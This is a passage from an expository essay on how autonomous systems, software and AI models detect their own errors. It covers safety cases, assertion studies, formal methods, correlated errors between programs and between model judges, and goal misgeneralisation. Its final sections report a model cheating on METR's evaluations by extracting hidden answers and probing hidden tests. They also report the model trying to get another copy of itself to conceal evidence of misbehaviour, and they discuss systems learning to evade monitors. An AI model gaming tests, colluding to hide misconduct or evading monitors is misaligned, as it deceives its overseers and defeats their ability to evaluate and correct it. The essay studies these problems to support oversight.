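4. Before or during a new task, the robot compares the current estimates with those from earlier runs and predicts its own performance.

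A route planner might assume that its map is up to date and that the robot's wheels don't slip. On a freshly polished floor, the checkers might score the map assumption 0.9 and the wheel assumption 0.4, where 1 means a perfect fit. If the robot arrived on time in 6 of 20 earlier runs with similar scores, it can estimate its chance of arriving on time at about 30%, even if it was on time in 90% of all its runs. This helps when a robot collected its success rates in a quiet corridor but has to work in a crowded one.

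Gautam and colleagues demonstrated the method on a robot navigation task, so their evidence covers the robot's predictions, not errors found while listing the assumptions. The list could still help at the design stage, since an engineer who replaces the wheels can look up which algorithms assume good grip. But an assumption that nobody lists gets no checker, and if it fails, the robot may make a confident prediction from scores that all look normal.

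Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, a company writes a safety case, a structured argument for the product's safety in which evidence supports specific claims. A safety performance indicator adds such a measurement and a threshold to a claim. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the company has evidence that the claim is false and that part of its argument needs revision.

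For example, a company might claim that its cars lose track of a visible pedestrian for more than a second at most once in 10,000 kilometres. If this happens five times in the first 10,000 kilometres, the claim is in doubt even if no car has hit anyone. A claim like this can also cover a service the cars depend on. Waymo could have claimed that 99.9% of waiting cars get an answer from a remote assistant within 30 seconds, and compared this with its records as the fleet grew.

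Counting accidents would often take too long. Fisher, Collins and colleagues write in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that aviation typically requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. At that limit, a fleet would have an expected 0.001 such failures in a million flight hours. At ten times the limit it would have 0.01, so there would probably be none in either case. An indicator therefore has to measure something more frequent, such as lost radio contact or aircraft passing too close to each other.

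The standard's indicators mainly inform the people responsible for the product, while an awareness requirement can also trigger an automatic response. A car with a faulty pedestrian detector may need both, so that it slows down at once and its engineers can find out why their claim was wrong.

### A drone that checks its own certificate

A regulator certifies a machine using evidence about certain conditions, but the machine and its surroundings change after certification. Fisher and colleagues propose that an autonomous system check whether it is still within the limits of its certification. They call this self-certification, although the system can only detect that it has left those limits, or is about to, and respond. It can't renew its own certificate.

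To do this, the system needs both a self-model and a safety model, which contains the limits and assumptions from the certification process. If a sensor should send 20 updates a second according to the self-model and the rate falls to ten, the system can treat the sensor as faulty. It might then inform an operator, rely on other sensors or change its mission. To detect wrong updates that still arrive 20 times a second, the system needs a further expectation about the data.

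The paper's main example is a drone that has to report its status to its operator at least once a second. Its self-model contains the statement

working(antenna) ⇔ send ∧ receive

which means that the antenna is working if, and only if, the drone can both send and receive. The drone's health monitor then reports that the antenna is damaged. In the example, a safety monitor concludes that the drone can't send, so it must be violating the requirement to report its status.

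That conclusion doesn't follow from the statement. A damaged antenna can't both send and receive, but it may still be able to send. Fisher and colleagues go on to say that the drone may have lost only the ability to receive, in which case it can still meet the reporting requirement. The self-model should therefore have separate entries for sending and receiving, or the drone might make an unnecessary emergency landing. The problem is easy to miss in a sentence such as "the antenna must work", but an engineer or a program can check which conclusions follow from a formula.

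If the descriptions are precise enough, designers can use them before the first flight. A model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a design, could let each component fail at any point and check whether the drone always responds safely. With ten components that each either work or don't, there are 1,024 combinations, more than people are likely to work through by hand.

Fisher and colleagues describe this approach but don't report an experiment with it. They expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand because safety cases are long, informal documents in which the necessary details may be hard to find. The safety model can also repeat mistakes in the safety case. They note that certification often assumes a fixed, finite set of hazards that engineers can identify in advance. If the original analysis overlooked a hazard, a drone's safety model copied from that analysis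 will also omit it.

### Twenty-four programmers write their own checks

None of these proposals came with data on how well people write expectations. Nancy Leveson, Stephen Cha and colleagues measured this for ordinary software in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990). Working independently, 24 programmers first wrote checks for an aerospace program from its requirements. Each then read the code of an existing version and added more checks. The experimenters ran the modified programs and compared the checks with a vote among several independently written versions.

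The checks exposed faults that a vote among 28 versions had missed on a million randomly generated inputs. Voting compares only final results, while a check can examine values inside the program. Suppose a program calculates a negative distance but still reaches the right final answer. A vote won't detect the fault, but a check for negative distances will, and the fault may matter with other inputs.

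The experiment also showed how unreliable such checks can be. Programmers differed greatly in their ability to write useful ones. Some checks might have caught an error but were in the wrong place in the program, and many raised false alarms. Checks written from the requirements alone were generally less effective than those checks combined with others written after reading the code.

That last result matters most for the 2005 claim, because a designer who states expectations in advance has only the requirements to work from. Part of the benefit seems to come later, when programmers know how the program reaches its results. The study doesn't test the claim directly, because the programs already existed. It shows that checks can find faults in finished code, but not how many faults the programmers would have avoided by writing the checks first.

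### Do assertions prevent faults?

Many programmers write expectations as assertions, lines of code that stop the program or report an error if a condition is false. Gunnar Kudrjavets, Nachiappan Nagappan and Thomas Ball studied two commercial software components at Microsoft in *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Faults* (2006). Files with more assertions per line of code had fewer faults per line, and the relationship was statistically significant.

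A larger study, *Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Casey Casalnuovo, Prem Devanbu and colleagues, 2015), found a similar pattern in popular C and C++ programs on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Functions that contained assertions had significantly fewer defects, although the effect was small. Developers were also more likely to add assertions to code they had largely written themselves and knew well.

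This makes the cause hard to identify, because people who know a piece of code may make fewer mistakes in it whether or not they use assertions. Suppose two groups of programmers each write 100 functions, and assertions have no effect.

| | Careful programmers | Other programmers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with assertions | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Faulty functions among them | 3 (5%) | 3 (15%) | 6 (7.5%) |
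| Functions without assertions | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Faulty functions among them | 2 (5%) | 12 (15%) | 14 (11.7%) |

Within each group, functions with and without assertions are faulty equally often, but in the combined figures, those with assertions are faulty about a third less often. Researchers can adjust for a programmer's experience and share of the code, but they can't easily measure carefulness.

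Assertions can also distort the figures in the other direction by revealing faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. A file with many assertions may have more recorded faults simply because people found more of them.

Later studies got mixed results. Pavneet Singh Kochhar and David Lo (2017) repeated part of the GitHub study on 185 Java projects and again found a small but significant relationship between assertions and defects. In *Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code* (2017), Steve Counsell, Tracy Hall and colleagues found only limited support for this relationship in two Java systems from the telecommunications industry. But they studied test code, where an assertion usually states the result a test should produce rather than an expectation the program checks during normal use. Their result therefore weakens the case for assertions less than a failed replication on the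 same kind of code would.

The relationship is therefore probably real, but it is small and may not be causal. These studies also counted assertions without recording when programmers wrote them, so an assertion somebody added after fixing a bug counts the same as one that led a programmer to rethink a design.

### "What needs to go right?"

The most direct evidence that stating expectations in advance helps find design errors comes from Amazon. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Chris Newcombe, Tim Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers specified parts of ten large systems in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing a system's possible states and steps. The engineers wrote down what must always be true, such as that the system never loses stored data, and what must eventually happen. They then described how the design works, including possible crashes and lost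 messages. A model checker searched the possible sequences of events for one that would violate a stated property.

In DynamoDB, one of Amazon's databases, this search found three bugs in the method for keeping copies of data. One could have lost data, and the shortest sequence of events that led to it had 35 steps. Extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had not caught it. In the storage service S3, the model checker found a bug in a method for redistributing data and another in the engineers' first proposed fix.

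Newcombe and colleagues found that asking "what needs to go right?" led to fewer errors than asking what might go wrong. This agrees with Anderson and Perlis's preference for describing normal performance over listing faults. But careful thought alone would probably not have revealed a failure that took 35 steps to occur. To find it, the engineers had to state that data must survive and have a computer search for a sequence of steps that would lose it.

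The bugs a model checker finds depend on which properties the engineers state. In one case, they specified a lock manager, a program that prevents two processes from changing the same thing at once. The model checker missed a bug that could stop the system from making progress, because they hadn't asked it to check for progress. The engineers also had no practical way to predict some slowdowns that emerge when many parts of a large system interact under heavy load.

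Ten years later, Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai described a wider set of methods in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025). Many teams at the company now use P, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of components that send each other messages. They used it when they changed S3 so that a program always reads the latest version of a stored file. A tool called PObserve compares the real system's logs with the P specification, in testing and in production.

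Engineers can therefore use one expectation to check both the design and the running service. Suppose the specification states that once S3 has confirmed a new version of a file, no later read may return the old one. Before the engineers write the final program, a checker can try different orders of messages and failures to see whether the design ever breaks this rule. Once the service is in use, PObserve can search the logs for a read that returned the old version after the confirmation. Only the second check would reveal that a programmer had implemented a correct design wrongly.

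PObserve reads logs after the events, so it can find violations but can't prevent them. It also needs logs that contain the right information. If they don't show when S3 confirmed the new version, nobody can tell whether a later read broke the rule. Engineers who write the specification first can find out which events the program must record.

These are Amazon's accounts of its own work, with no comparison group, and its engineers chose which systems to specify and which successes to describe. Even so, they are stronger evidence that stating expectations can expose design errors than the studies of assertions are, because they identify particular bugs and explain how the engineers found them. They don't show how many of those bugs the same engineers would have found by spending the time on another method. The engineers also found the DynamoDB bug only after code reviews and tests, so the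 specification didn't save them the work of writing the faulty code.

### From databases to robots

Nearly all this evidence comes from ordinary software, but some of it should carry over to autonomous systems. A robot's software also contains components that exchange messages and wait for each other. Model checkers search for deadlocks like the one that stopped Remote Agent's plan on Deep Space One. Engineers could use the same methods to check that two components use matching units, deadlines or rules about who may stop the robot.

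The methods are harder to apply to the physical world. A database can record exactly which version of a file it returned, but a robot has to infer from a camera image whether the parcel is on the desk. A model checker can explore only the events included in its description of the surroundings, so if that description has no invisible fence, the check will never show the vehicle getting stuck at one. The methods are harder still to apply to a learned policy, because there may be no statement of how it should choose an action, although designers can specify what its actions should achieve.

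To measure the benefit for robots, an experiment could have several teams design software for the same delivery task. Half, chosen at random, would write down their expectations before programming, while the others would spend the same time on an ordinary design review. The experimenters would count the design errors each team found before its robot's first run, then expose all the robots to the same unfamiliar problems. Random assignment would prevent careful teams from favoring one method, and giving every team the same time would separate the benefit of writing expectations from that of thinking longer.

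### Time, upkeep and false alarms

Learning a specification language may take less time than many engineers fear. Newcombe and colleagues report that Amazon's engineers learned TLA+ well enough to get useful results in two to three weeks. Writing and checking each specification takes additional time, and a small team may prefer to use it to test a prototype. The time is easier to justify for a spacecraft that nobody can repair after launch than for a robot that can safely stop in a corridor until somebody collects it.

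Designers also can't write a separate expectation for every state, as a literal reading of the 2005 claim would require. A system with 20 yes-or-no conditions has more than a million possible states. Designers need statements that apply to many states at once, such as "The altitude is never negative", a single line that covers Schiaparelli's whole descent.

Checking expectations while the system runs uses some of its computing power. Souza and colleagues write that logging events takes at most 5% of the monitored system's resources, and usually less than 1%, while the monitor normally runs on a separate computer. In one test, their monitor processed 137 pairs of events a second. A robot with 20 sensors, each sending 20 updates a second, produces 400 events a second, which would have been too many for that monitor. Today's computers are faster, but a small drone may have only one, which it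 also needs for flying.

Any change to the system can also make an expectation wrong. If engineers give the parcel robot a larger battery and the robot becomes heavier, its old limits for speed and braking distance may cause false alarms. A limit that has become too loose is more dangerous, because no alarm reveals it. Recording the reason for each limit makes such changes easier to handle. For example, an engineer who reads "The robot stops within 0.8 metres, assuming a total weight below 30 kilograms" can see which number to recalculate. Designers also have to test their checks, because many in Leveson and colleagues' experiment reported errors that didn't exist.

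### Foreseeing the result but not the cause

A sceptic can object that designers will state only what they already foresee. If they had thought of an invisible fence, they could have programmed the vehicle to deal with it, and if they hadn't, they wouldn't have written an expectation about it. The 2004 desert race seems to support this objection. Schmill and colleagues point out that all 15 vehicles had to complete a mile-long obstacle course to qualify, yet each met a situation in the race that it wasn't prepared for.

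A designer can foresee the result of a problem without foreseeing its cause, as Anderson and Perlis illustrate with their rescue robot. The expectation "The vehicle gets at least 50 metres further along the route every five minutes" could be violated because of a fence, an embankment, soft sand or a broken axle, even if the designer foresaw none of them.

This reply works better for monitoring than for design. Writing down the progress expectation would have made the vehicle's builders ask what it should do when it stopped making progress, even if they still didn't know that its sensors could miss a fence. They could then have programmed it to reverse and try another route. The expectation would also have made simulations more useful. If a simulator places thousands of random obstacles along the route, a program can pick out every run in which the vehicle falls behind. The builders can then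 examine those runs before the race and find causes they hadn't thought of.

Designers still have to remember to state the general expectation, and even experienced engineers sometimes forget. Progress is one of the most obvious things to expect of a lock manager, yet Amazon's engineers left it out of their check. A standard list of questions would make such omissions less likely. For each component, the designer could ask how long it may go without input, when it must finish, which outputs are physically impossible, and what would show that it is getting closer to its goal.

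## Errors that a system's own expectations cannot reveal

A monitor can detect an error only if its expectation doesn't contain the same error. Suppose a designer has answered all these questions for the parcel robot, but the labels of two desks are swapped on the robot's map. The planner uses the map to choose a destination, and the monitor uses the same map to check that the robot has arrived. The robot drives to the wrong desk, but its position matches the expected one, so the monitor raises no alarm.

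### From 1% to 10%

Suppose a policy makes an error in 10% of cases and its monitor misses 10% of errors, whatever their cause. In 1,000 cases, the policy makes 100 errors and the monitor misses 10 of them, which is 1% of all cases. Now suppose some of the policy's errors come from a source the monitor shares, such as the map. The monitor misses all of these and still misses 10% of the rest.

| Share of the policy's errors with a shared source | Errors detected in 1,000 cases | Errors that pass |
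|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 (1%) |
| 20% | 72 | 28 (2.8%) |
| 50% | 45 | 55 (5.5%) |
| All | 0 | 100 (10%) |

The policy is equally accurate in every row, but the number of alarms falls as the monitor shares more of the policy's errors. A designer who looks only at the alarms could therefore conclude that the policy is best where the monitor is worst. A test with artificial faults may not prevent this mistake, because a monitor that detects 90% of those faults could be in any row of the table. The designer needs to know how many of the policy's own errors the monitor misses.

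### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers have long hoped that different people writing the same program separately will make independent errors, so that their versions can check each other by voting on each result. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

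Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the others gave correct results in more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Going by the test statistic in the paper, about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

More than one programmer made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. If the first program had been used to monitor the second, it would probably have confirmed all 37 wrong answers.

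About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities shared some of them. Knight and Leveson had used a specification that earlier experimenters had already debugged, and they didn't think it caused the shared faults. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. Their experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. It shows that voting can be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, but not that voting is useless. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

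In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with language-model agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is often different. Eighty-one pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same tests.

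Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. About two thirds of the possible groups never failed. Those that did averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419, so voting seems to have removed nearly all mistakes except the shared ones. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups written by a single model achieved less than 30%.

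### When models judge models

Developers who use one language model to check another face the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave judges pairs of answers and asked which was better. Their main group consisted of five open-weight models (models anyone can download), each with two different prompts, which made ten judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

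effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With n = 10, the result is about 3.5, so even a unanimous vote of ten is much weaker evidence than it appears.

Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve.

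This doesn't mean a developer should choose the weaker judge. Suppose a frontier model judges 1,000 pairs and gets 80 wrong, and a second judge then checks its choices. The figures below are rough estimates based on the accuracies and correlations in the study.

| Second judge | Exposes, of the 80 errors | Wrongly disputes, of the 920 correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model (8% errors, correlation 0.56) | 32 | 32 |
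| An open-weight model (34% errors, correlation 0.07) | 44 | 304 |

The weaker judge exposes more of the system's errors because it shares fewer of them, but only about one in eight of its objections is right, compared with half of the stronger judge's. It would be worth using where a missed error would have very serious consequences and somebody has time to check every objection.

Some of the errors that judges appear to share may come from wrong labels. If the label that says which answer is better is wrong, every good judge will appear to make the same mistake. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently makes errors in 4% of cases. The judges' apparent errors would then have a correlation of almost 0.5. Hossain and colleagues flipped some labels at random and found that this hardly changed the result for the ten open-weight judges, but those judges make so many errors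 of their own that a few bad labels matter less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge were wrong in largely the same cases, and it lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible reason.

A model may also overrate its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code patches and rate them, then compared these ratings with ratings of the same patches in a new conversation. In the new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the model wrote and rated a patch in the same reply, the AUROC fell to 0.89, mainly because the model rated its faulty patches too highly. In one test of code with security flaws, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation implied that the patch was its own.

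The effect depended on whether the patch appeared as the model's own earlier output. Telling the model that it had written the patch, or letting it reason for longer, made little difference. The effect largely disappeared when the model rated another model's patches in the same format. A developer who tests a self-monitoring agent on a fixed collection of other models' mistakes will therefore overestimate how well it works. Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and short conversations, so the size of the effect in long tasks is unknown.

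Moving the review to a new conversation is easy, but it removes only this one bias. In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, agents reviewed finished software repairs written by separate agents and were still far too confident. Kaddour and colleagues also checked for self-preference, a tendency to favour one's own work. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches did succeed more often, which explains part of both differences. The test covered only 25 tasks, but every average was too high whichever model wrote the patch, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

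### Running past the coin

In all these cases, the system and its monitor at least had the right goal. A system can also learn a goal that its designers didn't intend. Every expectation derived from that goal may then hold even though the system fails at its intended task.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before. The reward was correct, since the agent got it only for reaching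 the coin. But going right had earned the same reward in every training level and was apparently easier to learn.

A monitor whose expectations were based on moving to the right would check that the agent keeps moving, avoids enemies and reaches the end in time. The agent would pass all of these checks, so it would meet its own prediction but fail by the other two standards for judging whether a system has gone wrong.

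Even a measure of the right result can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repeat of the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because a character that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident. The agent would still have met an expectation of success in at least half the levels.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever it seemed uncertain about its next action. This improved its results, but the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Nothing seemed unfamiliar to the agent until it reached the wall and the level didn't end. Asking at random moments worked better, since some requests came early enough to be useful. Asking when a detector found unusual patterns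 in the agent's internal activity worked no better than asking at random.

To see how much the timing of these requests could improve, Trinh and colleagues then trained two programs to decide when to ask for help, this time on the levels with misplaced coins. Both did far better than the earlier methods. The program that received the game's images asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one that received only the agent's internal activity asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges instead, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues therefore suspected that the agent's internal activity contains no information about the coin. If they are right, a monitor that reads a policy's internal features can miss whatever the policy has learned to ignore, however well the monitor is trained.

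### Eleven hours or 270

An agent can also satisfy a measure of success in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task doesn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

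The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the longest tasks in the suite take people about a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far outside the range the suite can measure. Excluding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Even the lowest figure assumes that METR found all the cheating, since any it missed counts as success. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

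An agent that monitored itself by predicting whether the hidden tests would pass would have had no reason to object to any of this, because a stolen answer would pass them as well as a real solution would.

### Where else expectations can come from

The obvious remedy is to derive expectations from what the designers want rather than from what the system has learned to pursue. For CoinRun, the designer could write "the agent collects the coin wherever it is" and give the monitor its own coin detector, which would reveal the error the first time the agent ran past a coin. Writing that sentence before training might also have led the designer to notice that the coin was always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position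 within the last fifth of the level was enough.

This remedy doesn't help when the designers forgot to state what they intended or stated it ambiguously. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the specification didn't make clear how programs should compare certain angles. Two methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different answers in borderline cases. A monitor written from the same specification could use the wrong method too.

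Expectations can also cover what a system is permitted to do. The designer of a coding agent could require that the tests pass and that the agent read and change only files in its own project folder. Copying an answer from elsewhere would then violate an expectation even if the answer is correct. Listing what is allowed is safer than listing what is forbidden because it also covers tricks nobody has thought of, though it will cause false alarms when the agent has a good reason to open another file. These expectations don't catch errors within the permitted scope, such as a bad patch in the right folder or a game-playing agent running past the coin it was meant to collect.

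A separately trained monitor can help with errors that come from the policy's own training or from the conversation it is in. How much it helps depends on what the monitor and the policy still share, such as training data, a specification or a map. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring this with a small set of trusted examples. The set should include errors the policy has actually made, since the results of Khullar and colleagues show that other errors can be misleading. But a small set gives only a rough answer. If the policy errs on 10 of 100 examples and the monitor misses 5 of those errors, the monitor's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

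In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when they must be as reliable as life-critical software needs to be. If two programs each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in a trillion runs, and nobody can test that many. A designer can still look for known common causes, such as a shared sensor or library, but can't show that there are no others.

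Feedback from outside can reveal an error even if the system and all its monitors share it. A person expecting a parcel will notice that it hasn't come, regardless of what the robot's map shows, but an inspector relying on the same map will not. Such feedback is often slow or expensive, but it doesn't have to cover every case. Suppose 5.5% of deliveries are wrong and pass every check, as in the third row of the first table. If a person inspects 50 deliveries chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 94%. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is about 40%. Random inspection won't prevent most errors, but it can show fairly quickly that the monitor is missing a type of error. Inspecting only the deliveries the system is unsure about would not show this, because the system is confident about the ones that pass its checks wrongly.

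### Fewer failures or fewer alarms

Better self-monitoring could also make a system harder to correct. A system that can predict when its behaviour will violate an expectation can use that prediction to change the behaviour or to hide the violation. If its developers train it to cause fewer alarms, they will reward both, because both reduce the number of alarms.

This is still mostly a concern about future systems. Khullar and colleagues point out that a model can judge its own work leniently without intending to deceive, so such leniency isn't evidence of a plan to avoid correction. But METR reports that, in incidents OpenAI shared with it, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. If a later model showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more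 worried, because the model could have learned to evade detection.

Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training, so the system isn't rewarded for satisfying them, and by preventing it from altering the monitor or its records. Similarly, METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training would put pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. Outsiders can't easily verify any of this. According to METR, determining whether a model behaves better or has only become better at evading its monitors requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which the usual pre-release evaluation doesn't provide. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's report before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.
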